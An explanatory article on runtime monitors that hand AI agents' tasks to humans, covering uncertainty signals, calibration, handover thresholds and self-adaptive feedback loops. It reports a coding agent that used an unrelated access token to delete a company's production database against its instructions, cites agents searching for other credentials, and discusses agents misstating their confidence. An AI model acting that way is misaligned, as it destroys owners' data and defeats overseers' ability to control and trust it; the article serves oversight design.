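# Runtime monitors that hand control to humans when an AI agent is uncertain

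## What a handover monitor does and how doubt is measured

A runtime monitor is a component that observes a running system and can change how it runs. It may pass control to a person, which is called a handover, or switch the system to a fallback mode, in which it does less or behaves more simply without waiting for a person. Engineers have designed such monitors for two decades in research on self-adaptive systems, which are programs that change their own configuration as conditions change. The problem takes a new form with AI agents, meaning language models that plan a task, call tools such as a command line or a web service, and work through many steps with little supervision. Sooner or later, an agent reaches a step where it lacks the information or authority to continue safely. The monitor has to stop it there, without stopping it so often that people end up doing the work themselves.

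### A rejected credential

On April 24, 2026, a coding agent at PocketOS, a small software company, deleted the company's production database and backups in nine seconds with a single call to its cloud provider, Railway, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing, when it encountered a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume, using an access token it found in a completely different part of the company's data, according to heise online's *AI agent deletes data*. The agent had a standing instruction not to run destructive commands unless someone explicitly asked for them, Chandler reported in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (2026).

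When the agent hit the mismatch, it could have guessed at a repair, asked someone, or stopped and reported the problem. It guessed, and nothing downstream caught it. Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab), adds that the token gave access to everything in the customer's account, and that the API ran deletions immediately while Railway's website held them for 48 hours. Railway has since recovered the data and now applies the same delay to both.

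In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) took 100 real coding sessions, cut each one midway, and had a second model steer the continuation to a point where the agent's own credential failed and a colleague's valid one lay in a nearby file. The three models they tested used the colleague's credential in between 1 and 6 of the 100 sessions. The rate is low, but an agent may meet such errors many times a week, and error messages rarely help it. *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most* (2026), a study of servers that connect agents to outside tools, found 67 credential-error messages that told the caller what to do next. In 62 of them, the advice was to change a configuration, visit a web page or run a terminal command. An agent that has only those tools can do none of these things, but it can ask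 a person or improvise.

A handover monitor has four parts: an uncertainty signal, a trigger, a recipient, and a plan for what happens during the wait, which is easy to forget. *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines an uncertainty signal broadly as any measured or recorded quantity that a later component treats as evidence of uncertainty. The trigger is the rule, usually a threshold, that turns the signal into a handover.

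Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has all four. Anthropic developed its "auto mode" partly in response to incidents like the one at PocketOS. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists a case in which an agent hit an authentication error and began searching configuration files for other tokens instead of asking for permission. In auto mode, a separate model, the classifier, reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed commands, and blocks commands that go beyond what the user authorised. The agent receives a reason for each block and may try another approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent stops and the user takes over. If no user is attached to the session, the software ends the process. The handover is triggered by the number of blocked commands and doesn't depend on the agent's confidence.

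The signal and the trigger are separate parts because the log can contain evidence of trouble without any rule to act on it. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents repair tasks and then broke the environment, for instance by making the source folder read-only. For each run, they marked the step at which the agent's tool output had shown that only outside help could restore progress. On faults of that kind, 98.6% of runs reached this point, after seven or eight steps on average. The agents then made about 39 more tool calls. The researchers also built a monitor that looks for a fixed pattern, such as a denied edit, a folder that belongs to the system administrator and a refused permission change on the same path. When the monitor finds the pattern, it reminds the agent to review what it can still do.

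Designs differ most in how they handle the wait for a person. Chen and colleagues had agents file handover tickets that include a resume condition, an observable fact such as "the agent can write to this folder again", so that everyone can tell when the wait is over. Xia and colleagues describe a compliance assistant that holds back a doubtful answer until a reviewer has seen it. *AC4A* (2026), an access-control system for agents, lets the operator choose whether an agent that is refused access requests the missing permission, looks for a way around the resource, or waits while the user confirms permissions that a model has inferred. Escalation is a handover in mid-task, where the system pauses for a person's decision, while deferral leaves a decision or a whole task to a person before the agent acts on it. Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Externalization in LLM Agents*, note a third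 arrangement in common use, in which the agent acts first and a person inspects the result before it becomes final, though this is too late if the agent has deleted something that can't be restored.

### Doubt that more information can remove

Whether an agent should ask, look something up or give up depends on why it is uncertain. Statisticians call uncertainty epistemic when more knowledge would reduce it and aleatoric when it would not. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) illustrates aleatoric uncertainty with the standard example of a fair coin toss. More data cannot raise a forecaster's accuracy above 50%.

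A single confidence figure hides the difference. Suppose two models of a coin remain plausible. If one predicts heads for certain and the other tails for certain, the average forecast is 50%, and one look at the coin would settle the matter. If both models predict 50%, the average is again 50%, and no study of the coin will help. The standard decomposition separates the two cases:

total uncertainty = average uncertainty within each model + disagreement between the models

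The total uncertainty is one bit in both cases. All of it comes from disagreement between the models (epistemic) when they contradict each other, and from the average uncertainty within each model (aleatoric) when they agree on 50%. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that a company deploys one language model, not a collection of plausible ones. The disagreement term is then zero by construction, and uncertainty from lack of knowledge is counted as irreducible noise.

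Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, go further and argue that the distinction breaks down once an agent can ask questions. For example, the answer to "When did the first Harry Potter film come out?" depends on the country. The doubt looks aleatoric because no knowledge of cinema would remove it, but it also looks epistemic because one follow-up question would. On one view they discuss, uncertainty counts as reducible until the agent decides to stop asking. They also cite measurements in which estimators meant to capture the two kinds separately ranked cases in almost the same order, with rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999.

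That criticism of the labels seems right, but a monitor can do without them. It needs to identify which action would reduce the doubt, and with what drawbacks. In the credential case, a retry shows whether the failure was a passing fault, and reading the configuration shows which environment a token belongs to. Only the owner can say whether they mind losing a storage volume. Lin and colleagues similarly pair sources of doubt with responses: clarification for an ambiguous request, retrieval or deferral for a missing fact, and a repeated or cross-checked query for an unreliable tool. Handing over too early is also an error. When Chen and colleagues injected a fault that cleared after two failed calls, ten runs in which the agent could escalate ended with an empty repair because the agent had called for help before trying again.

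### The usual signals

Most monitors use a few signals. The table follows Lin and colleagues for signals that come from a model's output, and Kirchhof and colleagues for novelty.

| Signal | What it measures | What it requires | Where it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | The number or phrase a model produces when someone asks how sure it is | Text output only | Figures tend to come out high and rounded |
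| Token probabilities | How much probability the model gave to the words it produced | Access to the model's output probabilities | Several wordings of one answer look like doubt |
| Disagreement between samples | How much repeated answers from one model differ | Several runs of the same step | A mistake the model makes every time looks like certainty |
| Disagreement between models | How much answers from different models differ | Several models | Models with similar training can share a mistake |
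| Novelty of the input | How far the input lies from examples seen in training | A measure of distance from the training data | A familiar-looking case can still be a hard one |

Researchers have fixed some of these weaknesses for plain text. A method called semantic entropy groups sampled answers by meaning and then measures the spread across groups, so "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" count as the same answer. Actions are harder to group. Lin and colleagues point out that two differently written database queries can return the same result, and that identical calls can return different results if the environment has changed in between. A monitor that compares proposed commands as text will measure doubt for the queries but none for the calls.

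All of these signals except the last describe the model, but part of an agent's risk lies outside it. If a web service returns stale data, the agent can be confident and consistent but still wrong. This is one reason to use signals from the environment, such as the pattern of refused commands that Chen and colleagues used.

### Calibration and discrimination

A signal's quality depends on its calibration and its discrimination. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the actual success rate. With perfect calibration, nine in ten of the runs an agent rates at 0.9 succeed. Discrimination is how well the signal ranks runs that will succeed above runs that will fail.

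The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). An evaluator sorts runs into bins by stated confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and actual success rate in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of runs. An ECE of 0 is a perfect score. The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen successful run had higher confidence than a randomly chosen failed run, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 means ranking no better than chance.

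Suppose an agent reports a confidence of 0.9 on five runs, of which four succeed, and 0.6 on another five, of which three succeed. The 0.9 bin has a success rate of 0.8, a gap of 0.1, and the 0.6 bin has no gap, so the ECE is 0.05. Pairing each of the seven successes with each of the three failures gives 21 pairs. The success has the higher confidence in 8 pairs, the failure has the higher confidence in 3, and the two tie in 10. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is (8 + 5) / 21, or about 0.62. This agent's confidence is therefore nearly accurate on average but only slightly useful for picking out the failures.

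The two properties can come apart completely. Let agents A and B attempt the same 100 tasks and succeed on the same 80.

- Agent A reports 0.80 every time. Its ECE is zero and its AUROC is 0.5. Any threshold hands over either all of its tasks or none.
- Agent B reports 0.99 on each task it completes and 0.95 on each task it fails. Its AUROC is 1, and its ECE is about 0.20, because it fails every task that it rates at 0.95.

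Agent B's signal is far more useful to a monitor. A trigger at 0.97 catches all 20 failures and interrupts none of the successes. Finding that threshold requires a record of past runs with known outcomes. An engineer can use the same record to remap the reported figures onto realistic ones without changing their ranking. Remapping can't make Agent A's signal useful, because its figures don't rank the runs. Some measures reward both realistic figures and good ranking (the best known is the Brier score, a scoring rule), but a single score doesn't show which of the two is lacking.

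An average can make a signal look more accurate than it is. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) inferred eight language models' estimates of their own accuracy on recorded human decisions such as loan approvals and content moderation. GPT-5-mini's average self-estimate was 80%, close to its actual accuracy of 78%, but on particular groups of cases its self-estimate ranged from 38 points too low to 27 points too high. ECE also depends on the choice of bins. Putting all of Agent B's reports into one bin from 0.9 to 1.0 lowers its ECE from 0.198 to 0.182 with no change in the agent.

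An agent may also report confidence in its next step, while the owner cares about the whole task. Lin and colleagues use a coin example to show that well-calibrated confidence in each step does not guarantee well-calibrated confidence in the task. Suppose a task has two steps, and each succeeds only if the same toss of a fair coin lands heads. A confidence of 0.5 is correct for each step. Multiplying the two gives 0.25, but the task succeeds half the time. If the second step needs tails instead, the product is still 0.25, but the task never succeeds.

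### Where to set the threshold

The rule for when an agent should hand over, given its probability of success, goes back to C. K. Chow's 1957 and 1970 papers on machine recognition, which *Robust Hypothesis Testing with Abstention* (2025) still cites. Chow considered a classifier that may decline to answer. If the loss from declining is a fraction c of the loss from an error, the classifier should decline whenever the probability that its best answer is correct is no higher than 1 − c. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states the rule with a c that can vary from case to case, which suits agents because a mistaken file read and a mistaken deletion do very different amounts of harm.

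For a handover the derivation takes a few lines. Let p be the probability that the agent's action succeeds, L the loss from a failure, h the cost of a person's time, and q the probability that the person gets it wrong. Letting the agent act costs (1 − p)L on average. Handing over costs h + qL. The monitor should therefore hand over when

(1 − p)L > h + qL, or equivalently 1 − p > h/L + q.

If the person never errs, q is zero and this is Chow's rule with c = h/L. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that for a perfectly calibrated model, this threshold is the only one that minimises expected loss. The q term accounts for the recipient's mistakes. Research on "learning to defer" does too, by taking the human expert's error rate into account when training a system. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) also allows for a fallible recipient, and it penalises the agent for every step it takes before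 deciding, so gathering more evidence is penalised too.

Suppose a failure costs 1,000, a person's time costs 20, and the person errs 1% of the time. A handover then has an expected cost of 20 + 10 = 30, so it is worthwhile when the agent's chance of failure exceeds 3%. If a failure costs a million, the threshold falls to just over 1%. It can't fall below 1%, because below that level the person is more likely to fail than the agent. If a failure costs 20 or less, a handover is never worthwhile.

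The 1% is the least reliable number in the example. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which 1,053 paid testers approved or rejected an agent's commands, one of which was clearly dangerous. They caught it 13.6% of the time. Anthropic sells the automated alternative, and the testers were not guarding their own code, so the figure may overstate how often reviewers miss dangerous commands. If a reviewer can only approve or reject, and misses a share m of the agent's failures, the expected loss after a handover is (1 − p)mL, so the rule becomes (1 − p)(1 − m)L > h. With m at 0.864, and assuming the reviewer never rejects a good action, a handover is worthwhile only when the chance of failure exceeds about 15%.

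The decision to hand over depends only on which side of a threshold the probability falls. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example with c = 0.2, where any probability above 0.8 leads to the same decision, whether it is 0.88 or 0.96. A signal can therefore be inaccurate over most of its range without doing harm, provided it is accurate near the threshold. Unfortunately, when stakes are high, the threshold is at the top of the range, where stated confidence clusters.

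If an agent reports 0.98 when its true success rate is 0.80, its reported chance of failure is 2%, below the 3% threshold, so it acts. It estimates an expected loss of 20, less than the 30 for a handover. The real expected loss is 200, so each such decision loses 170 more on average than a handover would. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that expected loss rises with the size of a constant bias in either direction, and that the bias shifts the effective threshold by the same amount. A bias of 0.18 lowers the threshold from 0.97 to 0.79, so the agent keeps control even when it fails one time in five. This weakness of Chow's rule has long been known. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) credits Fumera and colleagues with showing that the rule performs poorly when the probability estimates contain significant error.

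An overconfident agent can waste up to 970 on a single decision here. An agent that doubts itself without cause wastes at most 30 per decision, through a needless handover, though it may do so on every task.

Someone also has to supply L and h, because an operator who does not set the threshold for escalating gets the model's default. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told models how accurate a prediction was likely to be but said nothing about costs. The models' thresholds, measured as the accuracy at which they escalated half the time, ranged from 53% to above 100%. A threshold above 100% means that, on the fitted line, the model would mostly escalate even when certain to be right. Neither size nor model family predicted a model's threshold.

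Designers disagree about which quantities in the rule a monitor can rely on, and so about what should trigger a stop. Some put the trigger in a feedback loop around the agent (the standard design is called MAPE-K), which measures the agent from outside and intervenes when a measurement crosses a limit. Others would switch the system to a simple, verified fallback at the last moment the fallback is still reachable, however confident the agent is. A third group would have the agent ask for help, since it has the closest view of its own task. A fourth would stop the agent whenever its next action could do serious harm, regardless of how uncertain the agent is.

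## The case for a feedback loop around the agent

Researchers who work on self-adaptive systems divide the software into two parts. The managed system does the work that users want done, and the managing system monitors it and changes its configuration when conditions change. *State of the Art on Self-adaptive Systems* (Hezavehi, 2025) illustrates the split with a network of battery-powered sensors. The managed system collects the data, and the managing system is meant to limit the energy this uses. A person can carry out part of the managing system's work (a human in the loop), or watch it run and step in only when necessary (a human on the loop).

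On this view an AI agent is a managed system, and separate software, the managing system, decides when to stop it. This is attractive because the agent doesn't have to recognise that it is in trouble. The managing system can use measurements that the agent doesn't have, such as the error rate of a web service or whether an operator is free. It can also take milder steps than stopping the agent, such as restricting it to read-only access. Claude Code's auto mode has this structure, since its classifier is separate from the agent.

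### One pass through the loop

The standard design for a managing system is MAPE-K (monitor, analyse, plan and execute, over shared knowledge), which Kephart and Chess described in 2003 as part of IBM's work on computers that manage themselves. *Who Is Responsible?* (Wiedholz, Paintner and colleagues, 2025) describes a version built for robots. One of its examples shows how the steps fit together when a drone's camera fails and the predictions of the model that interprets its images become uncertain.

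1. Monitor: at regular intervals, the managing system reads the messages that the drone's components publish. Images have stopped arriving, and the vision model's confidence has dropped.
2. Analyse: it compares the readings with rules that engineers wrote in advance. Both symptoms match a rule. The engineers rated missing images as an error and low confidence as a warning, so the images come first.
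3. Plan: each rule lists several possible repairs, because one symptom can have several causes. A live map of which component feeds which shows that the vision model depends on the camera. Restarting the camera is cheap and could clear both symptoms.
4. Execute: it sends the restart command, and on the next pass it checks whether the symptoms have gone.

The rules and the map are the shared knowledge. If the restart fails, the system can degrade gracefully, giving up some of its function to keep the rest safe. Hezavehi describes work by Purandare and colleagues (2023) that lets small drones stabilise and finish the flight, loiter in the air, or land on the spot. A designer could use the loitering time to call an operator, and have the drone land by default if nobody answers.

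Wiedholz and colleagues tested their loop on an underwater robot benchmark and on a perception task. The loop traced simultaneous faults to their causes and made fewer unnecessary repairs. It also performed about as well as existing methods designed for faults that occur one at a time.

In the drone example, the vision model has low confidence even though nothing is wrong with the model. A coding agent's confidence can likewise fall because a credential has expired or a tool has started returning nonsense. A monitor that responded by switching to a stronger model would not fix the expired credential.

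A feedback loop has to measure a problem before it can respond, so it works best on problems that develop slowly. Chen and colleagues' coding agents kept working long after they were stuck, leaving ample time for a loop to intervene. The PocketOS agent, however, destroyed the database with one call. The only warning signs before that call were a failed credential and the use of a token from an unrelated place, and a loop would have needed a rule for exactly that pattern. To prevent this kind of damage more generally, the managing system must inspect each command before it runs, as the classifier in auto mode does.

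### What the loop can be uncertain about

Weyns (2020), quoted by Hezavehi, defines uncertainty as any lack of firm knowledge that could make a decision to adapt the system less trustworthy. The managing system makes that decision, so the uncertainty is about the managing system's decision, not the agent's. The agent's confidence can be high even when the managing system's information gives good reason to doubt that leaving the agent alone is wise. A handover monitor should trigger on that doubt, using the agent's confidence as one piece of evidence.

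Several taxonomies list the sources of this uncertainty. In a 2017 review of 51 studies, Mahdavi-Hezavehi and colleagues sorted the sources into six classes, and Weyns and others add people as another source. The table gives an example of each source involving a coding agent.

| Source of uncertainty | What the managing system may not know | Example with a coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Whether its picture of the system is complete and current | It lists a token as valid only for testing, but the token also works in production |
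| Goals | What the users want, or which goal matters more | The user wants the migration finished tonight and also wants no outage |
| Environment | What will change outside the system | A web service changes its interface |
| Resources | Whether enough time, money or computing power remains | The agent reaches a usage limit halfway through a repair |
| Managed system | How the system will behave | An updated language model handles errors differently |
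| Adaptation functions | Whether its own sensors and commands work | A stop command doesn't reach a process that is already running |
| People | Whether someone is available and able to help | The reviewer is in a meeting |

Looser requirements can handle some of this uncertainty. RELAX, a requirements language that Whittle and colleagues introduced in 2009, lets engineers mark the requirements that a system may temporarily fall short of. For example, a strict requirement to read every sensor once a second might become a requirement to read every sensor at intervals as close as possible to one second. The engineer also records which conditions make the relaxation necessary and what the system can measure to detect them. RELAX defines phrases such as "as close as possible to" in fuzzy logic, where a requirement can be satisfied to any degree between 0 and 1, so a managing system can compare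 options even when none is fully satisfactory. Hezavehi cites later work by Ramirez and Cheng (2011), who derived such satisfaction scores automatically from relaxed goals and tried the method on an intelligent vehicle system.

The distinction suggests a simple policy for handovers. When a requirement can slip, such as "Finish the migration tonight", the system can fall back to a slower or more limited mode without asking anyone. A threat to a requirement that can't slip, such as "Do not delete customer data", justifies calling a person.

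The thresholds are also uncertain. The trigger for a handover is one kind of guard, the engineering term for a condition for moving from one mode to another. *Tuning Self-Adaptation in Cyber-Physical Systems through Architectural Homeostasis*, by Gerostathopoulos, Skoda and colleagues, uses the example of a team of simulated cleaning robots that look for a charging dock when their batteries fall to 20%. The authors call the 20% an educated guess, since 19% would not clearly be too little or 21% too much. They therefore added a second feedback loop on top of the first, which changes the number in a guard, measures how long dirt then stays on the floor, and uses the result to choose the next change.

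Each scenario ran 100 times. When four robots shared one dock, those with adjusted guards charged more often but for shorter periods, and cleaned the floor sooner. A related mechanism added new mode changes that fired with a probability of 0.001 at each check. Some worsened performance, but one of the better ones shortened the queue by sending robots to the dock at different times.

Tuning a handover threshold this way would be riskier. The robots produce a steady supply of measurements, and a bad guard only leaves the floor dirtier. Handovers interrupt people often, but the disasters they are meant to prevent are rare. If one unsupervised action in 10,000 destroys data, about nine in ten trials of 1,000 such actions will pass without a disaster. A tuner that counted interruptions and losses would therefore usually record no losses and adjust the threshold to interrupt people less. Gerostathopoulos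 and colleagues did their calibration in training simulations, and a handover threshold needs at least that precaution.

### What researchers in the field believe

Hezavehi, Weyns and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty in Self-Adaptive Systems*, surveyed researchers who build these systems, in two stages with just over 50 people each. The respondents defined uncertainty in different ways. Of the 53 whose first-stage answers were analysed, 25 described it as a lack of knowledge, 11 as unpredictable situations, and others as, for example, noise or deviation from expected behaviour. Sixteen agreed that self-adaptive systems would be unnecessary without uncertainty, and 34 disagreed.

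Fifty-two respondents said that engineers should deal with uncertainty both before deployment and while the system runs. In practice, 17 used systematic methods, seven improvised, and 29 said their approach depended on the source of the uncertainty. Only seven linked a particular source to a particular method, and for six of them the source was the environment. These answers contain no proven method for handling an uncertain goal or an unreliable reviewer.

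In the second stage, 36 of the 51 respondents (71%) thought that a self-adaptive system could deal, at least to some extent, with changes that nobody anticipated when building it. The other 15 argued that a system can't monitor what its designers never thought to measure, and can't respond in ways they didn't build in. This objection matters a great deal for AI agents, which people use because they can attempt tasks that no one has specified in detail.

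The best reply in the survey is that a system can often detect the consequences of a change without identifying its cause. One respondent described a robot that can no longer turn right. Several faults could cause this, but knowing that the robot can't turn right may be enough to plan a route without right turns. Chen and colleagues' monitor for stuck coding agents also relies on consequences.

Respondents disagreed about what the system should do next. Nine would adapt its existing actions, four would have it devise new ones, and three would use a default fail-safe action. *Understanding Uncertainty in Self-adaptive Systems* (Calinescu, Mirandola and colleagues, 2020), an earlier report on the same stage, describes the fail-safe action as over-conservative. For a handover monitor, though, it looks like the best of the three, because it is the only one that doesn't require the system to determine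 what has changed.

The 71% figure measures opinion. Many respondents filled in the questionnaire at the field's own conferences, and seven of the optimists argued that such systems should cope in principle. Calinescu and colleagues also report that 82% thought the modelling language might be unable to express relevant facts about a system or its surroundings. For safety-critical systems, 86% said that providing assurances, meaning evidence that the system will meet its goals, was an open challenge.

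### A model of the person on call

A loop that calls for help needs an estimate of how likely the help is to succeed. Cámara, Moreno and Garlan, in *Reasoning about Human Participation in Self-Adaptive Systems* (2015), worked out such an estimate for an industrial system that collects readings from devices at wind and solar power plants. When new devices exceed the capacity of the servers in use, the system has to add another server, which it can do in two ways.

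The automatic method activates a server that is already in place. The system allows ten seconds for this, and throughput rises by 80 requests per second. The automatic method can attach only new devices to the new server. An operator can redistribute all the devices, which raises throughput by 150 requests per second, but this takes longer and the operator may fail. Both methods raise the running cost by a dollar an hour.

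Cámara and colleagues describe the operator with three factors, which they adapted from work on computer security by Eskins and Sanders.

- Opportunity is whether the operator can do the task at all. Here the operator must be on site and not busy, or the system doesn't call.
- Willingness covers passing conditions such as stress, which the model rates from 0 to 10. The willingness score is (10 − stress) / 10.
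- Capability covers lasting attributes such as training, on a scale from 0 to 1. Training above 0.8 gives a capability of 1, and training below 0.4 gives a third of the training score. In between, capability equals training.

The operator's probability of success is their willingness times their capability. An operator with training of 0.6 and stress of 3 has a willingness of 0.7 and a capability of 0.6, so the probability of success is 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. If stress rises to 8, willingness falls to 0.2 and the probability of success falls to 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. A novice with training of 0.3 has a capability of 0.1, so at a stress of 3 their probability of success is 0.07.

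The handover rule in the previous section used a fixed probability q that the person gets it wrong. In this model, q depends on who is on duty and what state they are in. It is 0.58 for the first operator and rises to 0.88 when that operator is under heavy stress.

Here automation is the fallback for a person, which reverses the usual arrangement. The system texts the operator and waits 50 seconds. If some devices are still unattached by then, it activates a server automatically.

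To compare this strategy with pure automation, Cámara and colleagues used a stochastic multiplayer game, a model in which players take turns and their moves can have random outcomes. One player is the system together with its operator, and the other is the environment, which in principle tries to keep the system's score as low as possible. Software called a model checker then computes the highest expected score that the system can guarantee, whatever the environment does. At each step the score is

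0.8 × (requests handled / maximum possible) + 0.2 × (1 − servers in use / servers available).

A system that handles 90% of the possible requests with three of its five servers scores 0.72 + 0.08 = 0.80 for that step. The analysis adds up these scores over a run of 200 time units. Here the environment only advances the clock, so the "game" amounts to calculating expected values.

The researchers repeated the calculation for combinations of training and stress across the whole range. Automation alone scored 112.75 every time, since it doesn't depend on the operator. Calling the operator first scored 114.66 on average, and more than 140 with a calm, fully trained operator. Choosing the better strategy for each combination raised the average to 118.17. Calling the operator first was the better strategy in about 45% of the combinations.

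Cámara and colleagues report an average improvement of 8.93, or nearly 8%, measured as the gap between the better and the worse strategy in each combination. The gain is smaller for a designer who would otherwise use the same strategy every time: 5.42 (4.8%) over always automating and 3.51 (3.1%) over always calling the operator.

The operator strategy does better overall, despite losing in most combinations, because its average gain where it is better is about 12 points and its average loss where it is worse is about 6. The automatic fallback limits the losses, because when an operator fails, the system loses some time but still gets the automatic result.

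For the same reason, the model recommends calling people who will probably fail. It stops recommending the operator only when stress exceeds 8, and at a stress of 8 even a fully trained operator has a 20% chance of success. The break-even point is therefore at about one in five, or lower. (The model never recommends an operator with training below 0.4, whose chance of success is at most 13%.)

That generosity would be a mistake for many decisions about AI agents. In the power-plant system, a failure is easy to detect because the devices are still unattached after 50 seconds. If a reviewer wrongly approves a dangerous command, the approval looks the same as a correct one, so no timer will trigger a fallback. A time limit does work well for unanswered requests, provided the default is to leave the command unexecuted.

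The figures depend on assumptions that no one had tested on people. Cámara and colleagues chose the formulas for stress and training to illustrate the method, and left live experiments for later. Oddly, under these formulas, raising an operator's training from 0.39 to 0.40 triples the chance of success. The analysis also starts with the operator on site and free, and assumes that automatic activation never fails. Only evidence on real operators under load can show whether the 45% applies outside the model. The more durable contribution is the idea that deciding whether to call someone should depend on that person's current condition as well as the machine's.

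In *Hey! Preparing Humans to do Tasks in Self-adaptive Systems* (2021), Nianyu Li, Cámara, Garlan and colleagues later examined whether the system can improve the operator's chances of success before the task begins. They considered operators who fail because the call interrupts them and they lack context. They proposed a preparatory notification, which tells the operator about a task before it arrives. The operator may ignore it, so they used a probabilistic model to decide when a notification is worth sending and in what form. Their example is a delivery operation that people and robots share.

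The idea carries over easily to agents. A monitor could alert a reviewer at a low threshold that an agent may soon need a decision, and stop the agent at a higher one. A single failed credential might justify an alert even though the agent should still be free to retry. Alerts would have to be rare, because each one also interrupts the reviewer.

### Loops with language models in them

Most attempts to combine self-adaptive systems with language models put the model in the managing system. *Generative AI for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reviews proposals to have language models read logs, forecast demand, draft adaptation plans and explain the system's decisions to operators. It draws much of this work from neighbouring fields, because the main conferences and journals on self-adaptive systems had published little of it.

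*POLARIS* (Pandey, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tests a design in which a language-model agent does the planning. The agent consults records of past incidents, simulates the effect of possible changes and proposes one. A separate verifier rejects any plan that breaks a fixed limit, such as a maximum of three servers. If a measurement passes a critical threshold, control moves from the language model to a simple controller with predefined rules. In the paper's example, the limit on response time is 750 milliseconds and the measured time is 900, so the simple controller reduces the quality of the service until the system is stable. This switch does not depend on the language model's confidence. It resembles Simplex, a design where a simple, verified controller takes over from a more capable one.

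Pandey and colleagues ran POLARIS on two standard test systems. On SWIM, which involves adding servers and adjusting service quality as load changes, it had a higher total score than existing methods. On SWITCH, a test system that itself contains AI, it reduced median response time by 27.3%, processor use by 14.9% and disruptive switches by 87.1% compared with the existing method. These are good results for a language model that manages other software, but they don't show whether a managing system can catch a language-model agent that is about to fail.

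Zhang, Yue and He (2026), in *Managing Uncertainty in LLM-based Multi-Agent System Operation*, address that problem more directly. They study a team of language-model agents that interpret ultrasound scans of the heart, and here the loop also monitors the agents themselves. When the system detects a doubt, it creates a record of the doubt's type, evidence and risk. It then tries to reduce the doubt, for instance by collecting more data or consulting another agent. If that works, the doubt is resolved. If the risk stays too high, the record moves to a state called "escalated", and the decision passes to a person or a higher-level agent. The record can also become "expired", which means that someone made the decision despite the remaining doubt and the system recorded this.

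Their examples show how such doubts arise. A general triage agent may treat a heart rate of 140 beats per minute as an emergency, while a paediatric agent would classify it as normal for a newborn. Or an agent may suggest a diagnosis with a confidence of 0.72, too low for a definite finding, because the scan lacks blood-flow measurements. Another agent can supply the missing context in the first case, but someone may have to repeat the scan in the second.

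The design has two features that handover monitors could adopt. First, the person who takes over sees the open questions, the evidence on both sides and the likely consequences, not just a request to approve or reject. Second, when people often override the agents, or the same kind of escalation recurs, the system treats this as evidence of a deeper fault. Keeping a record of each doubt also helps with a problem described by Xia and colleagues, which is that later human review can't restore a signal lost between two software components.

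So far this is a proposal. The paper contains no measurements, although Zhang and colleagues write in their abstract that the case study shows improved reliability. The design also requires the agents to supply calibrated confidence estimates. This assumes that much of the problem is already solved, because a loop has little need to correct for an agent's poor judgement if the agent can already estimate accurately how likely it is to be right.

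### A managed system that reacts to being watched

These designs usually assume that the managed system doesn't change its behaviour because something is watching it. That assumption is safe for a camera or a server, which can't gain from a false reading, but less safe for people, as Cámara and colleagues acknowledged. Their model puts the operator on the same team as the system, but they cite Eskins and Sanders's warning that people's motives may conflict with policy. They planned to model operators as separate players in later work.

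Zhang and colleagues partly address strategic behaviour among agents and people. They list it as a source of uncertainty that more information cannot remove, and they would respond to conflicts between agents by adding arbitration or limiting how many act at once. But the loop still treats each agent's confidence estimate as evidence, and they propose no check for an agent that has something to gain by misstating it.

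Security research drops the assumption more fully. Hezavehi describes a 2018 study by Cámara and colleagues that uses a stochastic game to protect a service from malicious clients, though those clients are outside the managed system. *Engineering Secure Self-Adaptive Systems with Bayesian Games* (2021), by Nianyu Li and colleagues, allows for hostile behaviour inside the system. It models each component as a separate player, and an attacker may have taken over some of them without the others knowing which.

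That is close to what a monitor for AI agents needs, but the threat is different. A compromised component serves an outside attacker, and the model describes what the attacker wants. An agent may misreport its confidence with no attacker involved, because its training rewarded confident answers or uninterrupted work. A managing system that can't rule this out should give more weight to measurements the agent doesn't report itself, such as the operating system's record of refused commands.

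## The case for switching to a simple, verified fallback

Aerospace and industrial engineers often work with capable controllers that they can't fully verify. In an approach called runtime assurance, they let such a controller run the system only while a simpler, verified one could still bring it to safety. A monitor keeps checking whether that recovery is possible, and hands control to the simple controller before it becomes impossible. The check depends on the state of the system and the effect of the next command, so it works the same way whether the command comes from a neural network, a buggy program or a person.

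In May 2016, a student pilot passed out while turning an F-16 at nearly 9g over Arizona. The aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while an instructor in another jet radioed the student three times to recover. A system called Auto GCAS then rolled the wings level, pulled up, and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, 2021). The unconscious pilot couldn't respond to alarms or radio calls, so the recovery depended on a system that could act without a human response.

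### The Simplex architecture

The best-known design for runtime assurance is Simplex, which Lui Sha and others developed at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s. It was originally designed for upgrading software. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes factories that kept outdated control programs because an error in a new one could stop production. Simplex let a plant try the new program while a trusted one stood ready to take over. To demonstrate it, the researchers built a controller that balanced an inverted pendulum and invited audiences to insert any bugs they liked. The bugs could not make the control worse than it had been. A version with three computers also withstood sabotage by someone with full administrator rights on one of them.

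Simplex has three components:

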